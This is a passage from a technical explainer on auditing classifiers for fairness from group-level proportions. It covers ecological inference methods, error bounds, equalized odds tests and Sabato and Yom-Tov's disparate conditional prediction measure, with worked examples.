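The sociologist W. S. Robinson, in *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (1950), illustrated the ecological fallacy with literacy data for people aged 10 or over from the 1930 US census. About 9.9% of foreign-born people were illiterate, compared with 3.1% of those born in the United States, so the correlation between being foreign-born and being illiterate was positive among individuals, at 0.118. Across the Census Bureau's nine divisions of the country, however, the correlation between the percentage of foreign-born residents and the percentage of illiterate residents was −0.619. Someone who saw only the division percentages might wrongly conclude that immigrants were more literate than other Americans. The correlation can reverse in this way if immigrants settle mainly in places where the native-born population is highly literate.

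Robinson's correlation between race and illiteracy was positive at every level but rose with the size of the unit, from 0.203 across individuals to 0.773 across the 48 states and 0.946 across the nine divisions. An auditor who replaces states with larger regions may likewise find that true and predicted proportions agree more closely, even though no individual prediction has changed.

Robinson's explanation also applies to a classifier. The correlation across areas depends only on the margins of each area's two-by-two table, while the correlation across individuals depends on the cells inside, which the margins do not determine.

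The correlation across regions can be very different from the correlation across individuals, as in the example of Left and Right. Because there are only two regions, and the one with more positives also has more positive predictions, the correlation between the two proportions across regions is 1. Across individuals, the correlation between true and predicted labels can be anything from −0.41 to 0.82. At −0.41, the classifier is more likely in both regions to predict positive for someone who is negative than for someone who is positive.

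### Equal prediction rates and total error

Sometimes an auditor knows that a classifier predicts the positive label for the same share of every group, but not what that share is. For example, a company might announce that its classifier satisfies demographic parity but not publish the prediction rates. The auditor can then calculate a minimum amount of error from the base rates alone.

Let p be the common prediction rate. The error is at least |π₁ − p| in group 1 and at least |π₂ − p| in group 2. On a number line, going from π₁ to p and then to π₂ is at least as far as going directly from π₁ to π₂. Therefore

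**error in group 1 + error in group 2 ≥ |π₁ − π₂|**

Zhao and Gordon proved this result in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (2019) and noted that at least one group's error must be at least half the difference in base rates. If a classifier marked equal shares of Left and Right, where the base rates are 30% and 70%, the two errors would add up to at least 40 percentage points, so at least one region would have an error of at least 20%.

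The choice of p affects the minimum error rate in each region. Marking 30% of each region allows perfect predictions in Left but misses at least 40 positives per 100 people in Right. Marking 70% allows perfect predictions in Right but wrongly marks at least 40 people per 100 in Left. Marking 50% produces at least 20 errors per 100 people in each region. If a region has exactly 20, they are all false alarms in Left or all misses in Right.

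The sum counts both groups equally, so it can be large even when the overall error is small. Under equal prediction rates, the lowest possible overall error is the smaller group's share of the population times the difference in base rates. A classifier reaches it by matching its prediction rate to the larger group's base rate. If Right made up 10% of the population, the overall error could be as low as 4%, but all the mistakes would be in Right, where the error would be 40%.

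When the prediction rates differ, Zhao and Gordon's bound becomes |π₁ − π₂| − |p₁ − p₂|. An auditor who knows both rates doesn't need this bound, because the sum of the two groups' minimum errors is a bound at least as high. For the actual figures in Left and Right, both methods give 20 points.

Zhao and Gordon also trained neural networks to predict who had a high income in 1994 US census data, where 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women did. To make the networks predict high incomes at more similar rates for men and women, they penalised a network whenever a second network could work out a person's sex from the first network's internal features.

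| | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Gap in prediction rates | 18.9 points | 2.8 points |
| Sum of the errors for men and women | 27.5 points | 36.0 points |
| Gap in errors | 11.5 points | 11.2 points |
| Overall error | 15.7% | 20.1% |

With the strongest penalty, the bound requires the errors to add up to at least 16.9 points, less than half the actual sum. The networks made both types of mistake, and the bound can count only the excess of one over the other. Bringing the prediction rates closer together barely reduced the gap in errors between men and women.

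### Prediction rates and equalized odds

A classifier can have equal prediction rates in two groups and still treat them very unequally. *Classification*, a chapter of an online textbook on fairness in machine learning, describes a hypothetical company that hires the same share of applicants from two groups but selects carefully in one and carelessly in the other. The company is then more likely to hire unqualified people from the second group, whose members will later appear to perform worse.

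Under equalized odds, we can drop the group subscripts from TPR and FPR and write the constraint as p_g = FPR + π_g · (TPR − FPR). Subtracting group 2's equation from group 1's gives

**p₁ − p₂ = (TPR − FPR) · (π₁ − π₂)**

McNamara (2019) derived this relation in *Equalized Odds Implies Partially Equalized Outcomes Under Realistic Assumptions*. If the base rates differ and the classifier is imperfect but better than chance, TPR − FPR lies strictly between 0 and 1, so the gap in prediction rates has the same direction as the gap in base rates but is smaller. Also requiring equal prediction rates would make TPR equal to FPR, as in a lottery. Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026) reach the same conclusion in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* and illustrate it with a bank that predicts which mortgage applicants will repay on time. In the example, 33.3%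 of experienced workers and 10% of young workers repay on time. The table compares three ways of selecting applicants, with figures for experienced workers before the slash and young workers after it.

| Experienced / young | Lottery | Equal error rates | Equal prediction rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted to repay | 30% / 30% | 43.3% / 34% | 30% / 30% |
| True positive rate | 30% / 30% | 70% / 70% | 70% / 70% |
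| False positive rate | 30% / 30% | 30% / 30% | 10% / 25.6% |
| Error | 43.3% / 34% | 30% / 30% | 16.7% / 26% |

An auditor who has only the proportions cannot distinguish the lottery from the classifier in the last column. The lottery satisfies equalized odds and is wrong more often about experienced workers. The classifier in the last column violates equalized odds and is wrong more often about young workers, although it is more accurate than the lottery for both groups. Unequal prediction rates do not prove a violation either, since the classifier in the middle column has them and satisfies equalized odds.

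Comparing the prediction rates with the base rates is more informative. Because TPR − FPR always lies between −1 and 1, a gap in prediction rates that is wider than the gap in base rates rules out equalized odds. Groups A and B have the same base rate, 40%, but prediction rates of 40% and 30%, so the classifier violates equalized odds. It could have the same true positive rate in both groups, or the same false positive rate, but not both. The auditor then knows that the classifier treats A and B differently, but not which group it treats worse.

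## Solving for the error rates when all groups are assumed to share them

An auditor may have reason to believe that a classifier satisfies equalized odds. Its owner may have trained it with a procedure that equalizes the groups' error rates, or may have announced that the rates are equal without releasing any predictions. The constraint for each group then takes the form already used to compare prediction rates:

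**p_g = FPR + (TPR − FPR) · π_g**

This is the equation of a straight line. If we plot each group as a point, with its base rate on the horizontal axis and its share of positive predictions on the vertical axis, every point lies on that line. The line's height at a base rate of 0% is the false positive rate, because every positive prediction in a group with no actual positives is a mistake. Its height at a base rate of 100% is the true positive rate. Two points determine a line, so two groups with different base rates are enough to calculate both rates.

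### The solution for two groups

The slope of the line is TPR − FPR = (p₂ − p₁) / (π₂ − π₁). Extending the line to base rates of 0% and 100% gives

**FPR = (π₂p₁ − π₁p₂) / (π₂ − π₁)**

**TPR = ((1 − π₁)p₂ − (1 − π₂)p₁) / (π₂ − π₁)**

The base rate rises from 30% in Left to 70% in Right, and the share predicted positive rises from 50% to 70%, so the line through the two groups has a slope of 20/40, or 0.5. Extending the line from Left down to a base rate of zero lowers the share predicted positive by 15 points, which gives a false positive rate of 35%. Extending it from Right up to a base rate of 100% raises the share by 15 points, which gives a true positive rate of 85%.

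| Per 100 people | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Truly positive, predicted positive | 25.5 | 59.5 |
| Truly positive, predicted negative | 4.5 | 10.5 |
| Truly negative, predicted positive | 24.5 | 10.5 |
| Truly negative, predicted negative | 45.5 | 19.5 |
| **Wrong predictions** | **29** | **21** |

The overall error is 25%, as Sabato and Yom-Tov also find. Without assuming that the regions share error rates, it could be anywhere from 10% to 70%. Both regions have the same false positive and false negative rates, but the classifier is wrong more often in Left because it misclassifies negatives more often than positives and Left has more negatives. An owner who claims both equal error rates and an overall error of 10% must be wrong about at least one of them.

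### When no shared rates fit

The formulas sometimes give a rate below 0% or above 100%. If the published proportions are accurate, this means that no single confusion matrix fits both groups, so the classifier violates equalized odds. The auditor can conclude this without knowing either group's actual error rates.

This test detects more violations than comparing the gap in prediction rates with the gap in base rates. For the hypothetical insurer, the base rates in Alabama and Colorado are 15.1% and 8.4%, and the prediction rates are 10.1% and 13.4%. The prediction rates differ by only 3.3 points and the base rates by 6.7, so comparing the gaps reveals no violation. But the line through the two states' rates slopes downward and reaches −31.7% at a base rate of 100%, where it gives the true positive rate. A true positive rate cannot be negative, so the insurer must treat diabetics or healthy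 people differently in the two states.

The same thing happens with real data. Sabato and Yom-Tov trained another income classifier, which predicts an income above $50,000 for 8.45% of women and 27.21% of men. The true figures are 10.88% and 29.98%. The gap in prediction rates is again slightly narrower than the gap in base rates, but solving for shared error rates gives a true positive rate of 96.0% and a false positive rate of −2.2%. A false positive rate can't be negative, so this classifier violates equalized odds.

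### Passing the test with two groups

With only two groups, a classifier can violate equalized odds badly and still pass this check. Two groups give two equations in two unknowns, which always have a solution if the base rates differ. The auditor can check only whether the solution lies between 0 and 1, since there is no third group to compare with the line. Every classifier with the proportions of Left and Right gives the same answer, 85% and 35%. One such classifier makes no mistakes in Right but wrongly marks 28.6% of negatives in Left as positive. Another tosses a coin for everyone in Left. Sabato and Yom-Tov therefore find it unsurprising when the proportions for two groups are compatible with equalized odds, or nearly so.

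A classifier passes more easily when the groups' base rates are further apart. The line equation turns each pair of error rates into a pair of prediction rates, and the pairs it can produce fill a fraction |π₂ − π₁| of all pairs of rates between 0 and 1. This fraction is 40% for Left and Right but only 6.7% for Alabama and Colorado. Real classifiers pass more often than these figures suggest, because any classifier with some skill tends to predict positive more often in the group with more positives, as equalized odds also implies.

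Similar base rates make the test stricter but the solution less stable. Suppose an insurer correctly marks 70% of diabetics and wrongly marks 10% of healthy people in both states. It then marks 19.06% of its Alabama members and 15.04% of its Colorado members as diabetic. The next table shows what happens if the published figure for Alabama is one percentage point too high.

| | Accurate figures | Alabama one point too high |
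|---|---|---|
| Predicted positive, Alabama | 19.06% | 20.06% |
| Predicted positive, Colorado | 15.04% | 15.04% |
| True positive rate | 70% | 83.7% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 8.7% |
| Error, with equally many members in each state | 12.4% | 9.6% |

An inaccuracy in p₂ changes the estimated true positive rate by (1 − π₁) / |π₂ − π₁| times as much, which is 13.7 times here and 1.75 times for Left and Right. The estimated false positive rate changes less because both states have base rates close to zero. To find the true positive rate, the auditor has to extend the line from 15.1% to 100%.

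If two groups have the same base rate, the formulas divide by zero. If their prediction rates also match, both groups fall on the same point on the plot, and infinitely many lines pass through it. If their prediction rates differ, as in groups A and B above, no shared error rates fit.

### More than two labels

For k labels, let A be the confusion matrix that all groups share, Π a table with one row of true-label proportions per group, and P the matching table of predicted-label proportions. The constraints for all groups then become a single equation:

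**Π A = P**

The solution is unique if k of the groups have linearly independent true-label proportions, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. If these are the only groups, A = Π⁻¹P. If there are more, the same A must fit them too for equalized odds to hold. A negative entry in A also rules out equalized odds, just as an impossible rate does with two labels.

If only r of the groups are independent in this sense, (k − r)(k − 1) numbers in the matrix remain undetermined. Each additional independent group reduces that count by k − 1, whereas without equalized odds it would add its own unknown error rates.

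Sabato and colleagues bound the error in such cases with a linear program:

**minimize 1 − Σ_g w_g · (π_g · diag(A))**

subject to Aᵀπ_g = p_g for every group, with no negative entries in A and every row adding up to 1. If no matrix meets these conditions, the classifier violates equalized odds. Maximizing the same expression gives the largest possible error.

For example, we can add a second region of equal size to the hypothetical election forecast for parties A, B and C.

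| | True shares, A / B / C | Predicted shares, A / B / C |
|---|---|---|
| Region 1 | 50% / 30% / 20% | 60% / 10% / 30% |
| Region 2 | 50% / 20% / 30% | 60% / 8% / 32% |

With three labels and two independent groups, two numbers remain free. Solving the program gives the following matrices. The values before each slash belong to the matrix with the smallest error, and those after it belong to the matrix with the largest error.

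| Smallest / largest error | Predicted A | Predicted B | Predicted C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Voted A** | 100% / 40% | 0% / 8% | 0% / 52% |
| **Voted B** | 20% / 80% | 28% / 20% | 52% / 0% |
| **Voted C** | 20% / 80% | 8% / 0% | 72% / 20% |

The overall error is between 25% and 70%. Without equalized odds, the same proportions would allow anything from 16% to 90%. Proportions from a third region would determine the matrix completely, unless that region's true shares were a weighted sum of those in the first two.

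### Many groups and Goodman's regression

With two labels and three or more groups, equalized odds requires all the points to lie on one line. If the proportions are accurate, a single group off the line disproves equalized odds. Real points almost never line up exactly, so an auditor might fit the closest line by least squares, the standard method of linear regression. The line's heights at 0% and 100% are then estimates of the false and true positive rates.

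Social scientists call this calculation ecological regression. The sociologist and statistician Leo Goodman proposed it in 1953 as a way to use totals for many areas to learn how two groups of people, such as black and white voters, behave. As in the election research described earlier, the true label corresponds to race and a positive prediction to a vote.

Zax (2018), in *Sixty Years of Goodman's Identity*, points out that if the rates really were the same everywhere, two areas would determine them exactly, and all the others would fall on the same line. Anyone who fits a line to scattered but accurate points is therefore already allowing the rates to vary. According to Zax, Goodman came close to stating this in 1959, in an article that lets the rates differ between areas as long as they have the same expected value.

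To see when the regression still works, let u_g and v_g be the amounts by which group g's true and false positive rates differ from their averages. Then

p_g = FPR + (TPR − FPR) · π_g + [π_g · u_g + (1 − π_g) · v_g]

The term in square brackets is the group's distance from the line. If u_g and v_g average zero at every base rate, so do these distances, and least squares estimates the average rates without bias. If the rates tend to be higher or lower in groups with high base rates, the fitted slope includes part of that tendency and the estimates are biased. Social scientists call this aggregation bias.

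### Why a perfect fit does not verify the assumption

Even if every point lies exactly on a line, the groups may have different error rates. Suppose the false positive rate and true positive rate both rise with the base rate, with FPR_g = 0.1 + 0.2π_g and TPR_g = 0.6 + 0.2π_g. Three groups of equal size have base rates of 20%, 50% and 80%.

| Base rate | Predicted positive | Actual TPR / FPR | Actual error | TPR / FPR from the line | Error from the line |
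|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 24% | 64% / 14% | 18.4% | 80% / 10% | 12% |
| 50% | 45% | 70% / 20% | 25.0% | 80% / 10% | 15% |
| 80% | 66% | 76% / 26% | 24.4% | 80% / 10% | 18% |
| **Average** | | | **22.6%** | | **15%** |

The shares predicted positive lie exactly on the line p = 0.1 + 0.7π. An auditor who assumed equalized odds would find a perfect fit and two plausible rates, a true positive rate of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.1. But this true positive rate is higher than any of the three groups' actual rates, and this false positive rate is lower than any of theirs, so the auditor would underestimate the error by a third.

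The fit is perfect because two squared terms cancel. Substituting the two rates into the constraint gives

p = π(0.6 + 0.2π) + (1 − π)(0.1 + 0.2π) = 0.1 + 0.7π + 0.2π² − 0.2π²

The same cancellation occurs whenever both rates change linearly with the base rate with the same slope, b. The pair FPR_g = 0.1 + bπ_g and TPR_g = 0.8 − b(1 − π_g) produces the line above for any b, but the actual error in each group exceeds the error calculated from the line by 2bπ_g(1 − π_g). Equalized odds is the case b = 0. For these three groups, the rates stay between 0 and 1 when b is between −0.125 and 1, so the average error can be anywhere from 10.3% to 53%. At b = 0.7, the classifier marks a larger share of people in groups with higher base rates, but its predictions within each group are unrelated to the true labels, and its average error is 41.6%.

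Such a pattern could easily arise. If an insurer treats a state's diabetes rate as evidence about each resident, it will mark more people as diabetic in states with high rates, including more of the healthy ones. Both error rates then rise with the diabetes rate, though not necessarily by equal amounts.

Zax suggests adding the square of the base rate to the regression. If its coefficient differs from zero, the error rates must vary with the base rate. A coefficient of zero does not prove that they are constant, as the example shows. With three or more true labels, the cancellation cannot hide the variation, but only if the rate for each label depends linearly on that label's own share and on nothing else the auditor has left out.

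Elff, Gschwend and Johnston (2008), in *Ignoramus, Ignorabimus?*, argue that the crucial assumptions of ecological inference concern individuals, so nobody can test them without individual data. Jiang, King and colleagues (2018), in *Ecological Regression with Partial Identification*, study models in which the rates change linearly with a group's composition, as in the example. Earlier researchers had considered such changes plausible but avoided modeling them because the data don't determine their size. Jiang and colleagues give bounds instead of a single estimate, and assembled 8,430 two-by-two datasets with known answers to study how well the bounds work.

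### Rates drawn from a common distribution

In *A Solution to the Ecological Inference Problem* (1997), the political scientist Gary King let the rates differ between groups while keeping a single estimate for each group. He assumed that the rates come from one common distribution, a two-dimensional bell curve cut off so that both rates stay between 0 and 1.

For a classifier, each group's proportions confine its true and false positive rates to a line segment, as in the calculation for Left. To apply the method, the auditor would use the proportions for all groups to estimate the centre and spread of the common distribution. A group's rates are most likely to lie where that distribution is densest along the group's segment. Each group's estimates therefore stay within its bounds, whereas Goodman's regression can produce impossible rates.

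Tam Cho's *Iff the Assumption Fits* lists three assumptions behind the basic version of King's method: that the rates follow the truncated bell curve, that they are unrelated to the groups' composition, and that nearby areas do not resemble each other beyond what the model explains. In simulations, breaking either the first or the third assumption alone did little harm, but breaking the second made the estimates badly wrong. When both true rates were 50%, King's estimates missed by an average of 25 standard errors for one rate and 14.7, in the opposite direction, for the other. Ordinary regression missed by 18.8 and 11.4 standard errors, so King's method overstated its precision even more.

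Tam Cho also made up six precincts in which the minority and majority votes for Bill Clinton are known. In the three that lean Democratic, 70% of minority voters and 60% of majority voters support Clinton. In the three that lean Republican, the figures are 50% and 30%. Minority voters make up a larger share of the Democratic precincts on average, so support for Clinton in both groups tends to be higher where the minority share is larger.

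| | Minority support | Majority support |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | 62% | 43% |
| Goodman's regression | 90% | 20% |
| King's basic method | 77% | 30% |

King's method comes closer than Goodman's, but its estimate of the gap between the two groups of voters is still more than twice the true gap. Fitting one line to the Democratic precincts and another to the Republican ones recovers all four rates exactly. But as Tam Cho stresses, it is hard to know which characteristic to separate the areas by. King's extended method can include such characteristics, but the analyst has to choose them.

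King argues that narrow bounds limit how wrong the estimates can be, however strong the aggregation bias. Tam Cho accepts that narrow bounds help but notes that the estimates remain biased even with unlimited data. For a classifier that predicts a rare condition, the bounds are usually narrow for the false positive rate but not for the true positive rate.

Freedman, Klein, Ostland and Roberts tested King's method in a 1998 review, which Collier, Sekhon and Stark (2009) reprinted as *On "Solutions" to the Ecological Inference Problem*. On data with known answers, King's estimates were similar to those from ecological regression and far from the true values, and the method's diagnostic checks were unreliable. The "neighborhood model", which assumes that ethnicity has no influence on votes within a precinct, was more accurate. If Hispanic voters are 100 of a precinct's 500 registered voters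 and a candidate gets 90 votes there, this model attributes 18 of them to Hispanic voters. King (1999), in *The Future of Ecological Inference Research*, replied that the review raised interesting issues but contained misrepresentations.

Applied to a classifier, the neighborhood model assumes that predictions within each group are unrelated to the true labels. That would be a poor starting point for an audit, since it assumes the classifier does no better than chance. But the model's success with voters shows that a regression can be badly wrong when rates vary with a group's composition.

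### The condition for estimating average rates

McCartan and Kuriwaki (2025), in *Identification and Semiparametric Estimation of Conditional Means from Aggregate Data*, state more exactly what an analyst must assume. They call their condition "coarsening at random". For a classifier, with Z_g standing for other known characteristics of group g and N_g for its number of members, it becomes

**E[TPR_g | Z_g, π_g, N_g] = E[TPR_g | Z_g]**, and likewise for FPR_g

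Here E means the expected value, given what follows the vertical bar. The condition allows the rates to differ between groups, but it requires that among groups with the same characteristics Z_g, neither a group's base rate nor its size helps to predict them. Identical rates are a special case. Both Goodman's regression and King's basic method assume that the condition holds without any characteristics Z_g, which McCartan and Kuriwaki consider implausible. In a study of voting by race, this assumption would mean that white voters in Seattle have the same preferences as those in a heavily Republican rural county in Georgia.

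The groups' composition must also vary enough after accounting for Z_g. For instance, if an auditor compares only states with similar age profiles, those states' diabetes rates may be too close together to determine the line.

McCartan and Kuriwaki estimate the rates with a regression that can account for many characteristics. They compared it with the older methods on 1,000 simulated datasets of 500 areas each, in which three known characteristics influenced both the rates and the areas' composition.

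| Method | Accounts for the characteristics? | Typical error, in percentage points | 95% intervals that contain the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goodman | no | 5.4 | 31% |
| Goodman | yes | 1.4 | 86% |
| King | no | 5.1 | 22% |
| King | yes | 1.6 | 74% |
| McCartan and Kuriwaki | yes | 1.3 | 99% |

Including the characteristics mattered far more than the choice between Goodman's method and King's. However, the simulation used the right characteristics, and an auditor cannot be sure of having them.

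A test on real data gave similar results. Florida's registration records show both race and party, so McCartan and Kuriwaki could check their estimates for 1,759 precincts in the Miami area. A plain regression overestimated the share of Republicans by 9 percentage points among both white and Hispanic voters and gave negative shares for black and Asian voters. One reason is that Cuban Americans are more Republican than other Hispanic voters. With 16 characteristics and the precincts' locations included, the estimates were off by 2 points for white voters, 0.4 for Hispanic voters and 2.5 for black voters.

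Because the condition is unlikely to hold exactly, McCartan and Kuriwaki recommend calculating how strong an omitted characteristic would have to be to change the conclusion. They estimated that low-income Americans who are not white breathe air with 2 micrograms more fine particles per cubic metre than low-income white Americans. An omitted characteristic could erase this difference if it explained slightly more than 3% of the remaining variation in both pollution and, roughly speaking, the areas' composition. A characteristic as strong as an area's location could easily reverse the finding, although one as strong as its poverty rate probably would not.

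They also propose a test of the condition, which checks whether the outcome changes linearly with composition once the analyst accounts for Z_g. The test has limited power and cannot detect rates that vary as in the three-group example. In simulations with only 50 areas, as in an audit of the US states, it also rejected the condition too often when the condition was true.

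## Measuring the smallest possible departure from equal error rates

Few classifiers have exactly the same error rates in every group. The hypothetical insurer's proportions rule out equalized odds, but different treatment of either a few people or many might explain them. In 2020, Sabato and Yom-Tov proposed measuring such violations as a share of the population and called the measure "unfairness". Sabato and colleagues renamed it disparate conditional prediction (DCP) in their 2025 paper.

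### A common baseline and local deviations

Suppose a classifier treats most people according to one baseline confusion matrix, whatever their group, and treats everyone else by local rules that can differ between groups. DCP is the smallest share of the population that the local rules must cover to reproduce every group's actual confusion matrix.

More exactly, take the people in group g whose true label is y. Their row of the confusion matrix is a mixture of two rows:

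**A_g(y, ·) = (1 − η_g(y)) · B(y, ·) + η_g(y) · N_g(y, ·)**

Here B(y, ·) is the baseline row, which is the same for every group, and N_g(y, ·) is the local deviation. The fraction η_g(y) is the share of these people who follow the deviation. Since they make up w_g · π_g(y) of the population,

**DCP = the minimum of Σ_g w_g Σ_y π_g(y) · η_g(y)**

over all baselines and deviations that reproduce the confusion matrices. DCP is zero if the classifier satisfies equalized odds and positive otherwise.

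The mixture only describes the error rates. The classifier need not contain two sets of rules, and DCP does not identify which individuals the deviation applies to.

### How many people must deviate

With two labels, we can calculate the smallest possible η from two numbers. Let a be the baseline false positive rate and b the false positive rate in one group. If a fraction η of the group's negatives deviate, and the classifier marks a fraction n of them as positive, then

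b = (1 − η) · a + η · n

When b is higher than a, the fewest people need to deviate if the classifier marks all of them, so n = 1. When b is lower, n = 0. Solving for η gives

- η(a, b) = (b − a) / (1 − a) if b > a
- η(a, b) = (a − b) / a if b < a
- η(a, b) = 0 if b = a.

Suppose the baseline false positive rate is 20%. For a group to have a rate of 36%, at least 20% of its negatives must deviate. The classifier then marks all of these people as positive, along with 20% of the others. For a group to have a rate of 10%, at least 50% must deviate, even though 10% is closer to the baseline. This is because always marking a person who had a 20% chance of being marked adds 0.8 to the expected number of positive predictions, while never marking that person removes only 0.2.

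The function η gives the same value for true positive rates as for false negative rates, because η(a, b) = η(1 − a, 1 − b).

### Finding the baseline when the confusion matrices are known

An auditor who knows every group's error rates can choose the baseline false positive rate and the baseline true positive rate separately. For the false positive rate, the task is to find the a that minimizes

Σ_g w_g · (1 − π_g) · η(a, FPR_g)

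Only a few values of a need checking. Between two neighbouring group rates, each term in the sum is concave, meaning that its graph bends downward like an arch. The sum is therefore concave too, so its lowest value on that interval is at one of the ends. Sabato and Yom-Tov therefore check only 0, 1 and the groups' own rates. Since 0 is never better than the lowest group rate and 1 is never better than the highest, one of the groups' rates always gives the minimum.

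The classifier with the lowest possible error in Left and Right finds every positive in both regions, so the positives contribute nothing to DCP. Its false positive rate is 28.6% (two sevenths) in Left and 0% in Right. Left's negatives make up 35% of the population and Right's make up 15%.

| Baseline false positive rate | Left's negatives who deviate | Right's negatives who deviate | Share of the whole population |
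|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 28.6% | 0% | **10%** |
| 14.3% | 16.7% | 100% | 20.8% |
| 28.6% | 0% | 100% | 15% |
| 100% | 71.4% | 100% | 40% |

The best baseline is Right's rate, 0%, so DCP is 10%. A compromise, as in the second row, does not help. The classifier never marks any of Right's negatives, so all of them have to deviate from any baseline above zero.

This classifier's error is also 10%. DCP cannot exceed the error, because we can always choose a perfect classifier as the baseline, and the people who deviate from that baseline are exactly those with wrong predictions.

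The published proportions for Left and Right thus allow a DCP of 10% with an error of 10%. They also allow a DCP of zero with an error of 25%, the equalized-odds solution found earlier.

### Combining DCP and error

A low DCP alone does not make a classifier good. One that tosses the same coin for everybody has a DCP of zero. Sabato and Yom-Tov therefore combine the two measures into what they call discrepancy:

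**discrepancy = β · DCP + (1 − β) · error**

The weight β lies between 0 and 1 and can represent relative harm. If treating one person differently from the baseline is three times as bad as one wrong prediction, β is 3/4.

An auditor who has only the proportions cannot calculate a classifier's discrepancy, but can find its minimum over all confusion matrices that satisfy A_gᵀ π_g = p_g. At β = 0, this minimum is the minimum error already derived, and at β = 1 it is the minimum DCP.

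For the insurer with equally many members in Alabama and Colorado, the minimum DCP is 1.25%. To reach it, the insurer would have to wrongly mark 11.9% of healthy members in both states as diabetic, and find none of the diabetics in Alabama but 29.8% of those in Colorado. Colorado's diabetics are 4.2% of all members, and 29.8% of them deviate, which gives the 1.25%. The error would be 21%. At the minimum error of 5%, the DCP would also be 5%. The classifier with the lowest DCP may therefore be too inaccurate to be useful, which is a reason to examine error as well.

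### The algorithm for two labels

The 2026 paper by Sabato and Yom-Tov reduces the problem of finding the minimum discrepancy to a manageable number of searches over one variable. A direct search would cover every group's error rates and the baseline together, which with 50 states means 50 unknown group rates and two baseline rates.

**One free rate per group.** The false negative rate, FNR_g, is 1 − TPR_g. The constraint for group g becomes

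FNR_g = r_g + q_g · FPR_g, with r_g = 1 − p_g / π_g and q_g = (1 − π_g) / π_g

For Left, this is FNR = −2/3 + (7/3) · FPR, and for Right it is FNR = (3/7) · FPR. The algorithm therefore only has to choose each group's false positive rate, within the range already found for it.

Once we fix the baseline false positive rate a₀ and false negative rate a₁, each group's contribution to the discrepancy depends only on its own false positive rate. The graph of that contribution is a valley made of straight segments, whose slope can change only where the group's false positive rate equals a₀ or its false negative rate equals a₁. The lowest point must be at one of these points or at an end of the group's range, so the algorithm needs to check at most four values for each group.

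For example, suppose β is 0.6 and the baseline has a false positive rate of 28.6% and a false negative rate of 0%. In Right, two of the four candidates are the same, leaving three.

| Right's false positive rate | Added to DCP | Added to error | Added to discrepancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 15% | 0% | 9% |
| 28.6% | 4.3% | 8.6% | **6%** |
| 100% | 30% | 30% | 30% |

Right does best by matching the baseline false positive rate. Left can match both baseline rates, so it adds nothing to DCP, but it adds 10 percentage points to the error and therefore 4 points to the discrepancy. The total discrepancy for this baseline is 10%.

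**From two dimensions to one.** The algorithm still has to choose the baseline's two rates, and trying every combination on a grid can take too long. Sabato and Yom-Tov studied cancers whose occurrence rates can be around one in a million, and a grid with steps that small in both dimensions would have about 10¹² points.

They use concavity again to avoid this. For a fixed a₀, the minimum discrepancy is concave in a₁ between neighbouring points on a short list. The list contains 0, 1 and the false negative rate that each group would have if its false positive rate were 0, 1 or a₀. The best a₁ is always on the list. The same holds with the two rates exchanged. Consequently, some best baseline meets one of two conditions:

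- Both of its rates come from fixed lists that the auditor can calculate from the proportions.
- It satisfies a₁ = r_g + q_g · a₀ for some group g, which means that this group could have exactly the baseline's error rates.

With 50 states, the fixed lists produce at most 10,404 pairs to check. The second condition adds 50 lines, one per state, and the algorithm searches along each line separately.

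**Finer grids where the function is steep.** The discrepancy can rise and fall several times along a line, so the algorithm evaluates it on a grid. If the discrepancy's slope is never steeper than L, grid points spaced γ/L apart are close enough to find the minimum to within a tolerance γ. But the slope can be very large when labels are rare. If a group's false positive rate is one in a million and the baseline's is two in a million, η changes 250,000 times as fast as the baseline. Using such fine spacing along the entire line would waste computation, so the algorithm uses it only where the function is steep.

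The algorithm instead divides each line wherever the formula for η changes or its slope could jump. It calculates a limit on the slope within each interval and spaces the points accordingly. The steep intervals are short, so the total number of points stays manageable. The algorithm returns the minimum discrepancy to within γ, along with the DCP and error of a solution that attains it.

### The frontier between DCP and error

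Running the algorithm for different values of β shows the tradeoff between lowering error and lowering DCP. Three solutions matter for Left and Right.

| | Lowest error | Equal false positive rates | Equalized odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate, Left / Right | 28.6% / 0% | 28.6% / 28.6% | 35% / 35% |
| False negative rate, Left / Right | 0% / 0% | 0% / 12.2% | 15% / 15% |
| DCP | 10% | 4.3% | 0% |
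| Error | 10% | 18.6% | 25% |
| Discrepancy at β = 0.5 | **10%** | 11.4% | 12.5% |
| Discrepancy at β = 0.6 | **10%** | **10%** | **10%** |
| Discrepancy at β = 0.75 | 10% | 7.9% | **6.3%** |

Below β = 0.6, the solution with the lowest error has the smallest discrepancy. Above 0.6, the equalized-odds solution does. At exactly 0.6 all three tie, and none of the other baselines that the algorithm has to consider gives less than 10%. Every classifier with these proportions therefore satisfies 0.6 · DCP + 0.4 · error ≥ 10%, or

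**3 · DCP + 2 · error ≥ 50%**

If we plot DCP horizontally and error vertically, no possible classifier lies below this line. In general, each β gives one such line, and together these lines form a lower frontier. Sabato and Yom-Tov call this frontier a Pareto curve, the usual term for the set of best trade-offs between two goals. The auditor can use it to answer three questions.

The classifier can satisfy equalized odds only if the minimum DCP at β = 1 is zero, as it is for Left and Right but not for the insurer.

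If the classifier's owner can show that it nearly satisfies equalized odds, with a DCP of at most 4% in Left and Right, its error must be at least (50% − 3 × 4%) / 2 = 19%.

Requiring the classifier to be accurate limits how close it can be to equalized odds. If its error is at most 20%, its DCP must be at least (50% − 2 × 20%) / 3 = 3.3%.

For the second question, Sabato and Yom-Tov also describe a shortcut: find the smallest β whose solution has a DCP within the known limit, and take that solution's error as the minimum. This can give the wrong answer. With a limit of 4%, the shortcut leads to the equalized-odds solution and a minimum error of 25%. But suppose the false positive rate is 29.1% in both regions, and the false negative rate is 1.2% in Left and 12.5% in Right. This classifier fits the proportions, has a DCP of 4% and is wrong about only 19.1% of people. The auditor should use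 the inequality, which is always valid:

error ≥ (minimum discrepancy − β · known limit on DCP) / (1 − β)

The shortcut fails because solutions can jump as β changes. The possible pairs of DCP and error between two solutions may all lie slightly above the straight line that joins those solutions, in which case no value of β produces these pairs. In Left and Right, for instance, the line gives a minimum DCP of 3.3% at an error of 20%, but the lowest any classifier can reach is 3.45%.

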